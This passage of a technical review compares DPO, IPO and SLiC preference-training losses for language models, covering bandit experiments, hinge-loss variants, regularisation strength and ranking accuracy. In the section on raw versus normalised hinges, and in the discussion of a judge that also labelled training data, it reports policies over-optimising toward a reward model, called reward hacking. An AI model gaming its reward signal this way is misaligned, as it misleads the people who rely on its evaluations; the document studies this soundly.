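Three single labels can also form a cycle, in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. The paper mentions this case but focuses on the ordered one. In a cycle, every response wins once and loses once, so DPO has a finite optimum, and the DPO and IPO losses are both lowest when the policy equals the reference model. DPO's failure in the ordered case therefore depends on there being a response that never loses or never wins.

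Another test, involving a response c that never wins, appears to contain a misprint. Both the preprint and the published paper give the dataset as {(a, b), (b, a)}, with the winner first. They report that DPO ignored the reference model, while IPO changed the probability of the unobserved response gradually with τ. But neither loss on that dataset contains c, and the two labels for a and b cancel out, so neither method would move the policy away from the reference model. The text describes two observed preferences and no comparison of a with c, which would fit {(a, b), (b, c)}. The reported result is therefore unusable as printed, but the claim behind it does not need an experiment, because DPO can always reduce its loss by making a response less likely if that response appears only as the loser.

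The published paper added larger tests, including one in which the judge had no preference among 1,000 responses and the dataset contained 1,000 random comparisons. The correct policy was therefore the reference model, which gave all the responses equal probability. With so few comparisons, chance alone leaves roughly 230 responses with only wins, 230 with only losses and 135 with no comparisons. When τ was small, DPO concentrated probability on a few of the apparent winners and pushed apparent losers to probabilities as low as e⁻⁵⁷. IPO also strayed from equal probabilities when τ was small, but it came close to them as τ grew. The penalty still had no effect on DPO at these larger values.

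A similar test with 100 responses varied the number of comparisons from 100 to 1,000. Both methods approached the correct policy as the data increased, but IPO needed only a fraction of the comparisons that DPO did. These tests show that τ has its intended effect in IPO but little effect in DPO when labels are scarce. They cannot show that IPO learns preferences better, because the judge had no preferences and an untrained policy would have scored perfectly.

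The published paper also includes a test with four responses in which the methods reportedly choose different winners. Preferences among the first three responses form a cycle. The table gives the chance that each row's response beats each column's, followed by averages over the four columns.

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ | Average win rate | Average log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 50% | 99% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0.60 |
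| y₂ | 1% | 50% | 75% | 25% | 38% | −1.15 |
| y₃ | 75% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 44% | −0.27 |
| y₄ | 75% | 75% | 75% | 50% | 69% | 0.82 |

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues report that with τ = 0.1, IPO chose y₄, which beats every other response, while DPO chose y₁. They attribute DPO's choice to y₁'s 99 per cent win rate over y₂, which log-odds weight heavily.

The preferences in the table do not support this claim. If all pairs are equally common, y₄ has both higher average log-odds and a higher average win rate than y₁. The best Bradley–Terry fit also ranks y₄ first, which agrees with the proof that such a fit ranks responses by win rate. It gives y₄ a reward about 0.85 higher than that of y₁, so at τ = 0.1, DPO's optimal policy would make y₄ thousands of times as likely as y₁.

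DPO's reported choice must have another cause, most likely a small sample. In the same test, DPO stayed far from the reference model even when τ was large. This could not happen with unlimited comparisons, because none of the preferences is certain. At τ = 10, DPO's most likely response would be only about 15 per cent more likely than its least likely one. The paper does not give the number of comparisons used here, and its code is not public. The example is further evidence that DPO overfits small samples, but it does not show that the two objectives favour different responses.

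### How far the argument applies to language models

The paper overstates its result when it concludes that its minimal experiments are "sufficient to prove" that IPO is better suited than DPO to sampled preferences. The experiments involve no text, and each response has its own parameter, so nothing prevents the policy from reaching the extreme solution. A language model is more constrained because its responses share parameters. Testing whether real training gets close to the extreme requires experiments on language models, which Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, and others later ran with IPO. Fisch and colleagues reply that the simple setting is closer to reality than it looks, because models have billions of parameters and far fewer labelled pairs to fit.

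The argument applies even though people are rarely unanimous, because it needs only unanimous labels, and any pair with a single label has them. More labels per prompt help DPO, which is why it has a finite optimum for most of the CoVal dataset. Shared parameters may help in a similar way. If two prompts are nearly alike and their labels conflict, a model that cannot distinguish them has to fit a compromise between the labels, as it would with two conflicting labels on one pair. The bandit tests do not include this effect.

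In some datasets the preferences are certain, for example where one solution to a mathematics problem is correct and the other is wrong. The developer then wants DPO's extreme solution, which never produces the wrong answer. But IPO's loss restrains the policy as strongly as it does for a pair where one person only slightly preferred one response.

Developers can also stop training early, as Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge. DPO gives a pair less weight as its gap grows, so a short run leaves every gap finite. But the learning rate and the number of steps then help β determine how far the policy moves. Early stopping also ends training on every pair at the same time. Fisch and colleagues analysed a simplified model in which the probability of a response depends only on how often it contains each word. In this model, DPO did the most damage, and did it soonest, on pairs with similar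 responses. Stopping in time to protect those pairs would leave the model undertrained on others.

RLHF also maximises log-odds, yet it seems to overfit less than DPO. Its reward model is trained on the same pairs, each labelled only once, and the rewards that fit them best are also infinite. In practice, developers regularise the reward model and it underfits, so the rewards stay finite and the KL penalty still constrains the policy. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues make this point. They attribute DPO's overfitting to the combination of unbounded log-odds and the lack of a separate reward model, so bounding the objective is only one possible fix.

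Fisch and colleagues repair the other half. They train a reward model on the pairs and then train the policy to match it, using the loss

(r(y₁) − r(y₂) − βρ)²

Any reward model with finite outputs gives every preference gap a finite target. IPO is the special case in which the reward is always 1 for the preferred response and 0 for the rejected one. The drawback of doing without a reward model is that IPO's target is the same however much better the preferred response is.

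Rho objects that IPO's uniform target exaggerates slight preferences and dampens strong ones, which may be too conservative for the more informative pairs. This describes pairs with one label well. When a pair has many labels, or the model treats many similar pairs alike, conflicting labels pull the gap in opposite directions, and it settles at (p − ½)/τ. A 55 per cent preference (p = 0.55) then produces a tenth of the gap that a unanimous one does. IPO can therefore reflect the strength of a preference only where the data contain disagreement about it.

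## Sequence Likelihood Calibration: a margin loss in three versions

Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC) uses a margin where IPO uses a fixed target. Training widens the gap between the two responses in a pair until the preferred one leads by the margin, after which the loss on that pair is zero. The name SLiC refers to three methods, which differ in how they measure this lead.

Researchers at Google introduced SLiC in 2022, before DPO and IPO existed, to improve summaries and other short texts without human preferences. In 2023 they applied the same loss to human comparisons and called this SLiC-HF, for "human feedback". Later that year, another Google paper replaced the raw log-probabilities in the loss with the log-ratio gap ρ. Most comparisons with DPO and IPO use this normalised hinge loss, and many simply call it SLiC.

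### The 2022 method: ranking a model's own drafts

SFT does not directly train a model to rank plausible texts by quality. Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022) aimed to add this training in *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*. The problem was already known from beam search, a decoding method that keeps several of the most probable partial texts and outputs the most probable complete one. A wider search finds more probable texts, but beyond a certain width the quality of the output falls. Developers had worked around this by correcting scores for length and blocking repeated phrases.

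The method adds a third stage after pretraining and fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model generates several candidates for each prompt in the fine-tuning dataset. A similarity score compares each candidate with the human-written target, using the model's internal representations of both texts over spans of one, two, four and eight tokens. The model then trains on a calibration loss plus a regulariser with weight λ. The calibration loss falls as the more similar candidates become more probable than the less similar ones.

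Zhao and colleagues tried four calibration losses:

- Rank loss takes two candidates and is zero once the more similar one leads by a fixed margin in log-probability.
- Margin loss does the same with a margin proportional to the difference in similarity.
- List-wise rank loss covers every pair in a sorted list of candidates, with a margin that grows with the number of places between them.
- Expected reward loss has no margin and raises the average similarity of the candidates, weighted by the model's probabilities.

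Zhao and colleagues compared the losses on four summarisation datasets, using a model with about 500 million parameters. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. Rank loss improved the average score by 4.27 per cent over the fine-tuned model, margin loss by 3.63, list-wise rank loss by 3.49 and expected reward loss by 3.47. They concluded that the order of the candidates matters more than how similar each one is to the target.

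This result is relevant to Rho's objection that IPO's uniform target discards the strength of a preference. Here a uniform margin did slightly better than one scaled to the difference in quality, but not in every case. On a dataset of Reddit posts, rank loss, which uses the uniform margin, had the lowest score of the four losses for single-word overlap.

The choice of regulariser mattered even less. The two options were cross-entropy, which is the ordinary SFT loss on the target text, and a KL divergence between the current model and the fine-tuned one. Unlike the penalty in RLHF, this KL term compares the two models' next-token probabilities along the target text, not on responses that the policy generates. Cross-entropy improved results by 4.06 per cent and KL by 4.09, while training without a regulariser improved them by 3.48, about 85 per cent of the gain. On the Reddit dataset, KL gave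 exactly the same scores as no regulariser, and cross-entropy lowered two of the three ROUGE scores and barely raised the third, so the benefit of regularising came from the other three datasets.

Calibration also removed most of the need for the workarounds. The calibrated models' output kept improving as beam search considered more candidates, and it was less repetitive. Correcting for length made almost no difference to the scores. The gains held for models from 50 million to 2 billion parameters. All of these results concern similarity to an existing text, so the method could bring a model closer to its training examples, but it used no information about whether people would prefer something else.

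### SLiC-HF: the same loss with human preferences

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, kept the rank loss and the cross-entropy regulariser but let human preferences decide which response should be ahead. The loss on a pair is

max(0, δ − log π(y_w) + log π(y_l)) − λ log π(y_ref)

The first term is a hinge loss. It is zero when the log-probability of the preferred response exceeds that of the rejected one by at least the margin δ, and positive otherwise. Zhao and colleagues set δ to 1, so the loss is zero once the preferred response is at least e (about 2.7) times as likely as the rejected one. Below the margin, the slope with respect to the log-probability difference is constant, so a pair that falls short by 50 gets the same gradient on that difference as one that falls short by 0.5.

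The second term is the SFT loss on a target text, y_ref, with weight λ. The target is either the human-written summary from the SFT data or the best of the model's own samples, and the two choices worked about equally well. Despite the notation, y_ref does not come from the reference model's probabilities. Zhao and colleagues describe this term as keeping the policy close to the SFT model, much as the KL penalty does in RLHF. The resemblance is loose, because the term raises the probability of particular texts without comparing the policy with the model it started from. It restrains the probabilities of other responses only indirectly, because they depend on the same parameters as the probabilities of the target texts.

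Neither term contains π_ref, so training needs no frozen copy of the SFT model. The PPO system that Zhao and colleagues used for comparison kept four models of equal size in memory: the policy, the reward model, the SFT model and a value model that predicts future reward. SLiC-HF needs only the policy during training, so its model weights take up a quarter of the memory. It saves less memory compared with DPO, because a developer can compute DPO's reference log-probabilities in advance.

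The preference pairs can come from two sources. In the "direct" variant, the policy trains on the human comparisons. These were 64,000 judgements of other models' summaries of Reddit posts, taken from the TL;DR dataset. This variant is about as simple to run as SFT.

The "sample-rank" variant trains a separate 11-billion-parameter model on the human comparisons and uses it to label new pairs. The SFT model writes eight summaries of each post in the SFT data, and the labelling model ranks them in a knockout tournament. Each of the seven matches supplies a preference pair. The method is still offline because sampling happens once, before the policy starts to train, but it is less simple than a method without a reward model.

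Zhao and colleagues built two kinds of labelling model. A ranking model, which compares two summaries and picks one, matched 73.2 per cent of held-out human judgements. A reward model, which scores each summary alone, matched 71.3 per cent.

### Results on Reddit summaries

The policy in the main experiments was a 770-million-parameter version of T5, a Google language model. The win rates below come from the ranking model, which compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. The SLiC-HF rows are for runs that used human-written summaries as y_ref.

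| Training | Average words | Win rate by the ranking model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 23.6 | 44.96% |
| Further SFT on the preferred summaries | 31.2 | 51.65% |
| Further SFT on the best of eight samples | 28.3 | 65.43% |
| SLiC-HF, direct | 41.0 | 82.92% |
| SLiC-HF, sample-rank with the reward model | 38.4 | 82.42% |
| SLiC-HF, sample-rank with the ranking model | 38.0 | 86.21% |

The second row and the direct variant use the same human comparisons. Imitating the preferred summaries raised the win rate by about 7 points, while contrasting them with the rejected ones raised it by 38. Most of the data's value therefore came from contrasting the two, at least according to this judge.

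However, the ranking model used as the judge was not independent of the training. It had labelled the pairs for the best sample-rank run and had been trained on the same comparisons as the direct variant. Zhao and colleagues also used it to choose the direct variant's checkpoint, the saved state of the model at one point in training. The lead of 86.21 over 82.92 per cent may partly reflect how well each policy learned to produce outputs that the ranking model ranks highly.

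The choice of checkpoint mattered because the direct variant's summaries kept getting longer during training, even as its hinge loss fell as expected. The figure of 41 words comes from a checkpoint where the increase was still moderate. Sample-rank converged reliably, though its summaries were also about 60 per cent longer than those of the SFT model. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the direct variant had trouble because other models had written its training summaries, which might differ greatly from anything their own model would produce.

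Human judgements supported the sample-rank results. For each of 100 posts, crowdworkers compared a human-written summary with summaries from the SFT model, a model given further SFT, and the SLiC-HF model. They chose the SLiC-HF summary as the best for 73 per cent of the posts and the human-written one for 13 per cent.

In a second test, Zhao and colleagues compared SLiC-HF with a 6-billion-parameter PPO model that OpenAI researchers had trained in 2020. They reused that model's published summaries because they considered PPO hard to implement and tune correctly. The SLiC-HF policy trained with the ranking model won 66 per cent of comparisons, a statistically significant lead. The policy trained with the reward model won 56 per cent, which was not significant.

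Part of this lead came from length. SLiC-HF's summaries averaged 37 to 38 words and PPO's 33. When Zhao and colleagues grouped summaries by their length relative to the human-written one, SLiC-HF and PPO performed similarly. The test therefore supports the claim that a small policy trained with SLiC-HF can match a much larger one trained with PPO, but not that it writes better summaries of the same length. SLiC-HF also used a larger labelling model, with 11 billion parameters compared with 6 billion for PPO's reward model. Both human tests used sample-rank, so they provide no evidence about the direct variant, which is closest to DPO and IPO.

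Using a larger policy helped much more than extra sampling. The sample-rank policy with 11 billion parameters reached a win rate of 96.1 per cent, as measured by the ranking model. Ranking 64 samples per post instead of eight raised the smaller policy's win rate only from 86.2 to 86.4 per cent.

### The normalised hinge loss

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, a paper mainly about how to sample better training pairs, changed the loss itself. They divided each response's probability by its probability under the SFT model. This puts the log-ratio gap into the hinge:

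max(0, 1 − βρ)

The loss is zero once ρ reaches 1/β, so the margin is 1/β. Liu and colleagues describe this loss as DPO with a support vector machine in place of logistic regression. A support vector machine is a classification method that separates two classes by a margin and ignores examples well beyond it.

Normalising also gives the loss a link to RLHF that SLiC-HF lacks. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, prove that the policy with the lowest normalised hinge loss is the optimal KL-penalised policy for the reward that a reward model would learn from the same pairs with a hinge loss. The normalised hinge reduces to the SLiC-HF hinge if the reference model gives every response equal probability, so in SLiC-HF only the cross-entropy term ties the policy to the SFT data.

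The reward behind the normalised loss reflects the size of a majority only coarsely. If more than half of the judges, but not all, prefer one of two responses to a prompt, the average loss is lowest when that response leads by exactly 1/β. With β = 0.1, the best gap is 10, whether the majority is 51 or 99 per cent. If the judges are unanimous, any gap of 10 or more gives zero loss.

Writing both hinges in terms of ρ shows how they differ. Let d be the reference model's own log-probability for the preferred response minus that for the rejected one. The policy's difference in log-probability is then ρ + d, so the hinge in SLiC-HF equals

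max(0, δ − d − ρ)

SLiC-HF's hinge reaches zero at a gap of δ − d, which varies from pair to pair, whereas the normalised hinge reaches zero at 1/β for every pair.

In this example, the reference model gives one response in a pair a log-probability of −40 and the other −60. With δ = 1 and β = 1, both methods have a margin of 1. The table compares them at the start of training, when the policy equals the reference model, for each way a judge might label the pair.

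| | Judge prefers the −40 response | Judge prefers the −60 response |
|---|---|---|
| SLiC-HF hinge, loss | 0 | 21 |
| SLiC-HF hinge, gradient | None unless ρ falls below −19 | Active until ρ = 21 |
| Normalised hinge, loss | 1 | 1 |
| Normalised hinge, gradient | Active until ρ = 1 | Active until ρ = 1 |

In this example, the two gradients are identical whenever both are active, raising log π(y_w) and lowering log π(y_l) with equal weight. The methods differ in which pairs they update and for how long. If the judge prefers the −40 response, SLiC-HF's hinge has zero gradient because the model already ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. The normalised hinge still widens the gap.

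If the judge prefers the −60 response, SLiC-HF's hinge loss stays above zero until the policy has reversed the original ranking. The normalised hinge loss reaches zero after a small shift, when the rejected response is still about 180 million times as likely as the preferred one. A zero loss therefore guarantees a correct ranking under SLiC-HF but not under the normalised hinge, which shares this limitation with DPO.

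### Responses of unequal length

A gap of 20 in log-probability often reflects length more than quality. If every token has a log-probability of −0.5, an 80-token response scores −40 and a 120-token response scores −60. The two columns of the table then correspond to a judge who prefers the shorter response and one who prefers the longer.

Under SLiC-HF's hinge, pairs like the first produce no gradient, while pairs like the second continue to produce one for a long time. Even if people preferred the shorter response half the time, nearly all of the training signal from such pairs would favour longer ones. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) makes a related point about rewards based on summed log-probabilities. When the preferred response is longer, the policy has to inflate the probability of long sequences to put it ahead, which increases the risk of degenerate text.

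This could be another reason the summaries grew longer in the direct variant of SLiC-HF. Summaries from several models probably vary more in length than eight samples from one model, which would also explain why sample-rank was more stable. Zhao and colleagues did not test this explanation or their own, and both could be true.

The normalised hinge removes the shorter response's initial advantage, because ρ is zero for every pair when training begins. Length still affects the calculation, however. Each log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so the same small change per token adds up to more in a longer response.

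### Raw and normalised hinges on the same data

Liu and colleagues trained the same 770-million-parameter policy with both hinge losses, on Reddit summaries and on the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dialogue dataset. They measured win rates against the SFT target texts with two evaluators, an 11-billion-parameter reward model trained on the human comparisons and PaLM 2-L, a large Google language model prompted with a few worked examples.

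| Task and source of pairs | Reward model: raw | Reward model: normalised | PaLM 2-L: raw | PaLM 2-L: normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, human comparisons | 87% | 84% | 61% | 67% |
| Summaries, ranked samples | 90% | 88% | 67% | 68% |
| Dialogue, human comparisons | 36% | 50% | 16% | 23% |
| Dialogue, ranked samples | 81% | 82% | 31% | 36% |

On dialogue, the normalised hinge scored higher on both measures. On summaries, the raw hinge scored higher with the reward model but lower with PaLM 2-L, which Liu and colleagues interpret as reward hacking, or over-optimisation. A second reward model, meant as a more reliable check, also gave the raw hinge higher scores on summaries, but it was trained on the same human comparisons and so may have shared the first one's biases. A bias towards long summaries would fit these results, since the normalised hinge's lead with PaLM 2-L was largest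 when training used the human comparisons, the kind of data on which SLiC-HF's summaries had kept getting longer.

The raw hinge in this experiment differs from SLiC-HF. Liu and colleagues set β to 0.05, which gives a margin of 20, whereas SLiC-HF used a margin of 1. They also labelled samples in separate pairs, without a tournament, and left out the cross-entropy term.

They dropped that term after finding that it made little difference. As they raised its weight from 0 to 500, the win rate with PaLM 2-L stayed between 67.3 and 67.8 per cent. This is consistent with the 2022 ablation, in which most of the gain remained without a regulariser. Both tests used pairs that the SFT model had written itself, the setting in which SLiC-HF also converged reliably. They provide little evidence on whether the term can be dropped when a policy trains directly on other models' responses, which is how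 most comparisons with DPO and IPO use the hinge.

### What later papers mean by SLiC

Later papers use the name SLiC for different losses, often without mentioning the difference. Tang and colleagues call the normalised hinge "SLiC" and note that they omit the original's supervised term. Calandriello and colleagues credit Liu and colleagues with refining the loss, then call the refined version the SLiC loss. *Cal-DPO* (2024), which modifies DPO, also defines SLiC as the normalised hinge.

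The label SLiC-HF is just as unreliable. In their 2024 study of over-optimisation, Rafailov and colleagues use it for the normalised hinge with no cross-entropy term. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, a 2024 survey by Winata, Zhao and colleagues, gives the same formula under that label in a table, although its text adds the word "normalized".

Other papers use the name SLiC-HF for a loss close to the original. Meng and colleagues compare their method with a hinge on raw log-probabilities plus an SFT term, but apply the SFT term to the preferred response instead of a separate target text. *RePO* (2025) likewise describes SLiC-HF as a margin on log-probabilities with a regulariser. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) takes its hinge from SLiC-HF but adds a different regulariser, which encourages the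 policy to give the preferred response a higher probability than the reference model does.

A finding about the normalised hinge loss may not hold for SLiC-HF, because the two losses give different gradients on the same pair, respond differently to length and usually differ in whether they include an SFT term. For example, the growing length of summaries in the direct variant is evidence about a hinge on raw log-probabilities, while Rafailov and colleagues' over-optimisation results for "SLiC" are evidence about the normalised hinge.

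Anyone training a model with standard software is likely to get the normalised version. In Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, part of a widely used open-source library, the "hinge" option applies the loss to normalised likelihoods, with β as the reciprocal of the margin. Users have to add any SFT term as a separate loss. PyTorch's equivalent is named "RSOLoss", after the sampling method in Liu and colleagues' paper, though its description mentions SLiC.

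## How strongly each loss holds the model to its reference

With the normalised hinge standing for SLiC, all three methods fit one formula. Tang and colleagues write the loss on a pair as f(βρ), so the methods differ only in the function f. With z for βρ, the functions are:

- DPO: f(z) = log(1 + e^−z), which is −log σ(z) written out
- IPO: f(z) = (z − 1)²
- Normalised hinge: f(z) = max(0, 1 − z)

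Each is a standard classification loss, used here to predict which of two responses the judge chose. Other classification losses would also give preference methods, and Tang and colleagues list several that nobody had yet used this way, including the exponential loss e^−z. They restrict f to convex functions, whose slope never decreases as z grows, but *DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a preference loss can be non-convex and still rest on a model of human choice.

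RLHF's objective includes a separate penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the reference model. The formula f(βρ) has no such term, so only the shape of f can keep the policy near the reference.

### What happens as the gap grows

The slope of f shows how hard a loss widens the gap, where it is negative, or narrows it, where it is positive.

| | z = 0 | z = 1 | z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.50 | −0.27 | −0.05 |
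| IPO | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| Normalised hinge | −1 | −1 just below, 0 just above | 0 |

The learning rate can compensate for the overall size of a loss, so it is useful to compare each entry with the first one in its row. DPO's push falls to about half its initial strength at z = 1 and a tenth at z = 3, but it never reaches zero. The hinge pushes at full strength up to z = 1 and then stops. IPO's push weakens steadily to zero at z = 1 and then reverses. At z = 3 it pulls the gap back twice as hard as it pushed at the start.

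The coefficient β determines the gap in log-probability that corresponds to a given z. With β = 0.1, z = 1 corresponds to a gap of 10 and z = 3 to a gap of 30. Halving β doubles both gaps.

All pairs share the model's parameters, so updates on other pairs can carry a gap well past 1/β. IPO then brings the gap back, but the hinge does not. IPO also reacts much more strongly when a gap goes the wrong way. At z = −3, IPO's slope is −8, four times its initial value, while DPO's is −0.95 and the hinge's is still −1. *Explicit Preference Optimization* notes that IPO's slope has no upper limit, which can make training unstable.

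Tang and colleagues conclude that for a given β, the hinge and IPO losses regularise more strongly than DPO. They repeat the IPO paper's test with three responses, in which *a* beats *b* and both beat *c*, using β = 1 and a reference model that gives the responses equal probability. DPO again converged on always producing *a*, while the policies trained with the other two losses stayed closer to the reference. From the formulas, IPO's optimum is 56, 29 and 15 per cent for *a*, *b* and *c*. The hinge loss first reaches zero at 67, 24 and 9 per cent, because each neighbouring pair needs a log-probability gap of 1, which makes the gap between *a* and *c* 2.

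That test uses unanimous labels, for which DPO's optimum is infinite. When raters disagree, the hinge loss can move the model further from its reference than DPO does.

### What each loss seeks when raters disagree

Suppose a share p of raters prefers response A to response B, and neither response appears in any other pair. Let z be β times the log-ratio gap in favour of A. A rater who prefers A contributes f(z) to the loss and one who prefers B contributes f(−z), so the average loss is

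p f(z) + (1 − p) f(−z)

For DPO, setting the slope to zero gives pσ(−z) = (1 − p)σ(z). Since σ(z)/σ(−z) = e^z, the optimum is z = log[p/(1 − p)]. Setting the slope to zero for IPO gives p(z − 1) + (1 − p)(z + 1) = 0, so the optimum is z = 2p − 1.

The hinge loss needs a different argument because it has a corner. Between z = −1 and z = 1, both groups of raters contribute, and the average slope is 1 − 2p. This is negative whenever a majority prefers A, so the loss keeps falling until z = 1. Beyond that, the raters who prefer A contribute nothing, and the loss rises with slope 1 − p because of those who prefer B. The optimum is therefore z = 1 for any majority short of unanimity.

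| Share preferring A | DPO | IPO | Normalised hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 100% | Infinite | 1 | Any value of 1 or more |

Dividing an entry by β gives the optimal gap. With β = 0.1 and a 60 per cent majority, DPO multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by about 58, IPO by 7 and the hinge by 22,000. At 99 per cent, the factors are about 10²⁰ for DPO, 18,000 for IPO and still 22,000 for the hinge. The hinge is looser than DPO for majorities below 73 per cent, the point where log[p/(1 − p)] equals 1, and tighter for larger ones. IPO holds the model at least as tightly as either at every level of agreement.

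All three losses move the model towards the response that most raters prefer. Tang and colleagues explain that this follows from a standard classification result, which requires a convex f with a negative slope at zero. The result applies to a model that can score every pair independently. A policy has only one log-ratio for each response, so the gap between responses A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Tang and colleagues therefore only conjecture that the result holds approximately for policies.

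An isolated pair with one label falls in the bottom row of the table. The other rows apply when conflicting labels on similar pairs average out, or when the developer allows for some chance that the labels are wrong.

In *C-3DPO*, Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025) argue that IPO does this. They read σ(τρ) as the policy's predicted probability that the judge prefers y_w. DPO's loss pushes this probability towards 100 per cent, while IPO's target of τρ = ½ corresponds to a probability of σ(½), or 62 per cent. On this reading, the softer label stops the KL penalty from vanishing, and the squared loss is incidental.

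Conservative DPO keeps the logistic loss but treats every label as wrong with probability ε. Its optimum is βρ = log[(1 − ε)/ε], or about 2.2 when ε = 0.1. DPO has the same optimum when a fraction 1 − ε of the labels favour one response. Past this point the conservative loss pulls the gap back, as IPO does, though its slope never exceeds ε while IPO's keeps growing. A finite target therefore doesn't require a squared loss. It doesn't require soft labels either, since the hinge loss treats every label as correct and still stops widening the gap at 1/β.

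### Equal β is not equal regularisation

Near the start of training, when z is small, a smooth loss is close to a parabola:

f(z) ≈ f(0) + f′(0)z + ½f″(0)z²

Here f′ is the slope of f, and f″ is the rate at which that slope changes. Because f′(0) is negative, the second term rewards a larger gap. The third term penalises the squared gap, which is zero when the policy equals the reference model. Tang and colleagues call the third term's average over the dataset the offline regularisation. It covers only responses in the dataset, while RLHF's KL penalty covers responses the policy generates.

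The ratio |f″(0)/f′(0)| measures how strong the penalty is relative to the reward. For DPO, f′(0) = −½ and f″(0) = ¼, so the ratio is ½. For IPO, f′(0) = −2 and f″(0) = 2, so the ratio is 1. Completing the square shows that any smooth loss with coefficient β behaves near the start like IPO with coefficient |f″(0)/f′(0)|β. DPO with β = 0.1 therefore starts out like IPO with β = 0.05, and at the same β, IPO holds the model to its reference twice as tightly as DPO.

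The same factor of two appears in the table of optima, where DPO's optimum is about twice IPO's with a 60 per cent majority. At 99 per cent it is nearly five times as large, because the parabola no longer approximates DPO's loss well. The approximation is good up to about z = 1, where its slope is −0.25 and the true slope is −0.27. The parabola reaches its minimum at z = 2 and then rises, while DPO's loss keeps falling, so no single conversion factor makes the two methods equivalent throughout training.

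The expansion is not useful for the hinge loss. The hinge loss is a straight line from the start of training up to z = 1, so f″(0) and the ratio are both zero. A ratio of zero means no regularisation, which is accurate early in training, when nothing slows the gap's growth. But the hinge restrains the policy through the corner at z = 1, which does not affect the derivatives at z = 0.

Tang and colleagues advise using a higher β for DPO than for IPO or the hinge loss to get the same strength of regularisation. Their experiments support this for IPO, which performed best at a lower β than DPO. Based on the table of optima, the advice on the hinge loss applies only to data in which most preferences are lopsided.

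A developer also has to check what the symbol means, because τ in the IPO paper is half of the shared β. The table gives IPO settings that match DPO near the start of training.

| DPO's β | IPO's β in the shared form | IPO's τ | IPO's target gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.0125 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 4 |

*Explicit Preference Optimization* uses one symbol, λ, for both DPO's β and IPO's τ. Hugging Face's trainer uses β for both, so its IPO target is 1/(2β). With this convention, setting both methods to the same value makes IPO's regularisation four times as strong as DPO's near the start. One factor of two comes from the notation and the other from the shape of the loss. The paper's dialogue experiments set λ to 0.1 for both methods, which gives IPO a target of 5, where the table would suggest 20.

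For IPO, Hugging Face's trainer averages the log-probabilities over the tokens of each response, while the IPO paper sums them. With the trainer's β at 0.1, the target is then a gap of 5 per token. For two responses of 100 tokens each, this equals a gap of 500 in the summed log-probabilities, so the trainer holds the model to its reference far more loosely than the paper's formula does at the same β. IPO coefficients can't be copied between codebases without checking whether each one averages or sums.

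### When a perfect fit leaves the ranking wrong

A finite target also limits which of the reference model's mistakes a loss can correct. In the earlier pair, the reference model gave the preferred response a log-probability 5 lower than the rejected one. The policy ranks the pair correctly only if ρ exceeds this deficit, D. If D is larger than IPO's target, 1/(2τ), a policy that fits the pair perfectly still ranks it wrongly. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* proves this, and also proves that if D is smaller than the target, any loss below (1/(2τ) − D)² guarantees the correct ranking. With D = 5 and τ = 0.05, the correct ranking is guaranteed once the loss falls from 100 to below 25.

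The normalised hinge has a similar limit at 1/β. DPO has none if the label is unanimous, since its optimal gap is then infinite.

When raters disagree, the majority needed for the optimal policy to rank the pair correctly depends on the loss. With β = 0.1 in the shared form and D = 5, DPO needs more than 62 per cent of raters to prefer y_w, IPO needs more than 75 per cent, and the hinge needs any majority. With D = 15, DPO needs 82 per cent, while IPO's optimal policy ranks the pair wrongly at any level of agreement. The hinge's optimal policy also ranks it wrongly unless the raters are unanimous, in which case the loss permits the correct ranking but does not require it.

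Language models often start out ranking some pairs wrongly and still rank them wrongly after preference tuning. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* reports that most of the preference-tuned models it tested ranked fewer than 60 per cent of pairs correctly on common datasets. One of them, Zephyr-7B-DPO, ranked 42 per cent correctly on a set of pairs with several human labels each. A model at DPO's optimum for those labels would have ranked about 99 per cent correctly (the median over a range of β).

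DPO's ability in principle to correct any pair, however large its D, was of little practical use. A 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data had corrected fewer than a tenth of the wrongly ranked pairs by the point of lowest validation loss. Training had mostly widened the gap on pairs that were already in the right order. This is probably because every pair starts at z = 0, where the loss has the same slope, so a pair with D = 50 gets the same initial push as one that the model already ranks correctly. By the time the model starts to overfit, few gaps have grown enough to overcome a large D.

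A wrong ranking may reflect only length rather than a bad model. The pairs that were hardest to correct were also substantially longer. With log-probabilities averaged per token, Zephyr's ranking accuracy was 54 per cent. The researchers also compared ranking accuracy with win rate, including in runs where they multiplied the reference model's part of DPO's loss by factors from 0 to 2. Both measures rose together while the model's parameters were close to their starting values, but further away, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. A loss that corrected every ranking could therefore produce a model that writes worse responses, so IPO's limit may sometimes be useful.

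### What a loss on the gap cannot achieve

IPO's target is the same whether the reference model already ranked a pair correctly or got it badly wrong. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that this kind of uniformity is a flaw in every loss that depends only on the gap, including DPO's. Their sequel, *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025), restates the argument and tests an alternative on larger models.

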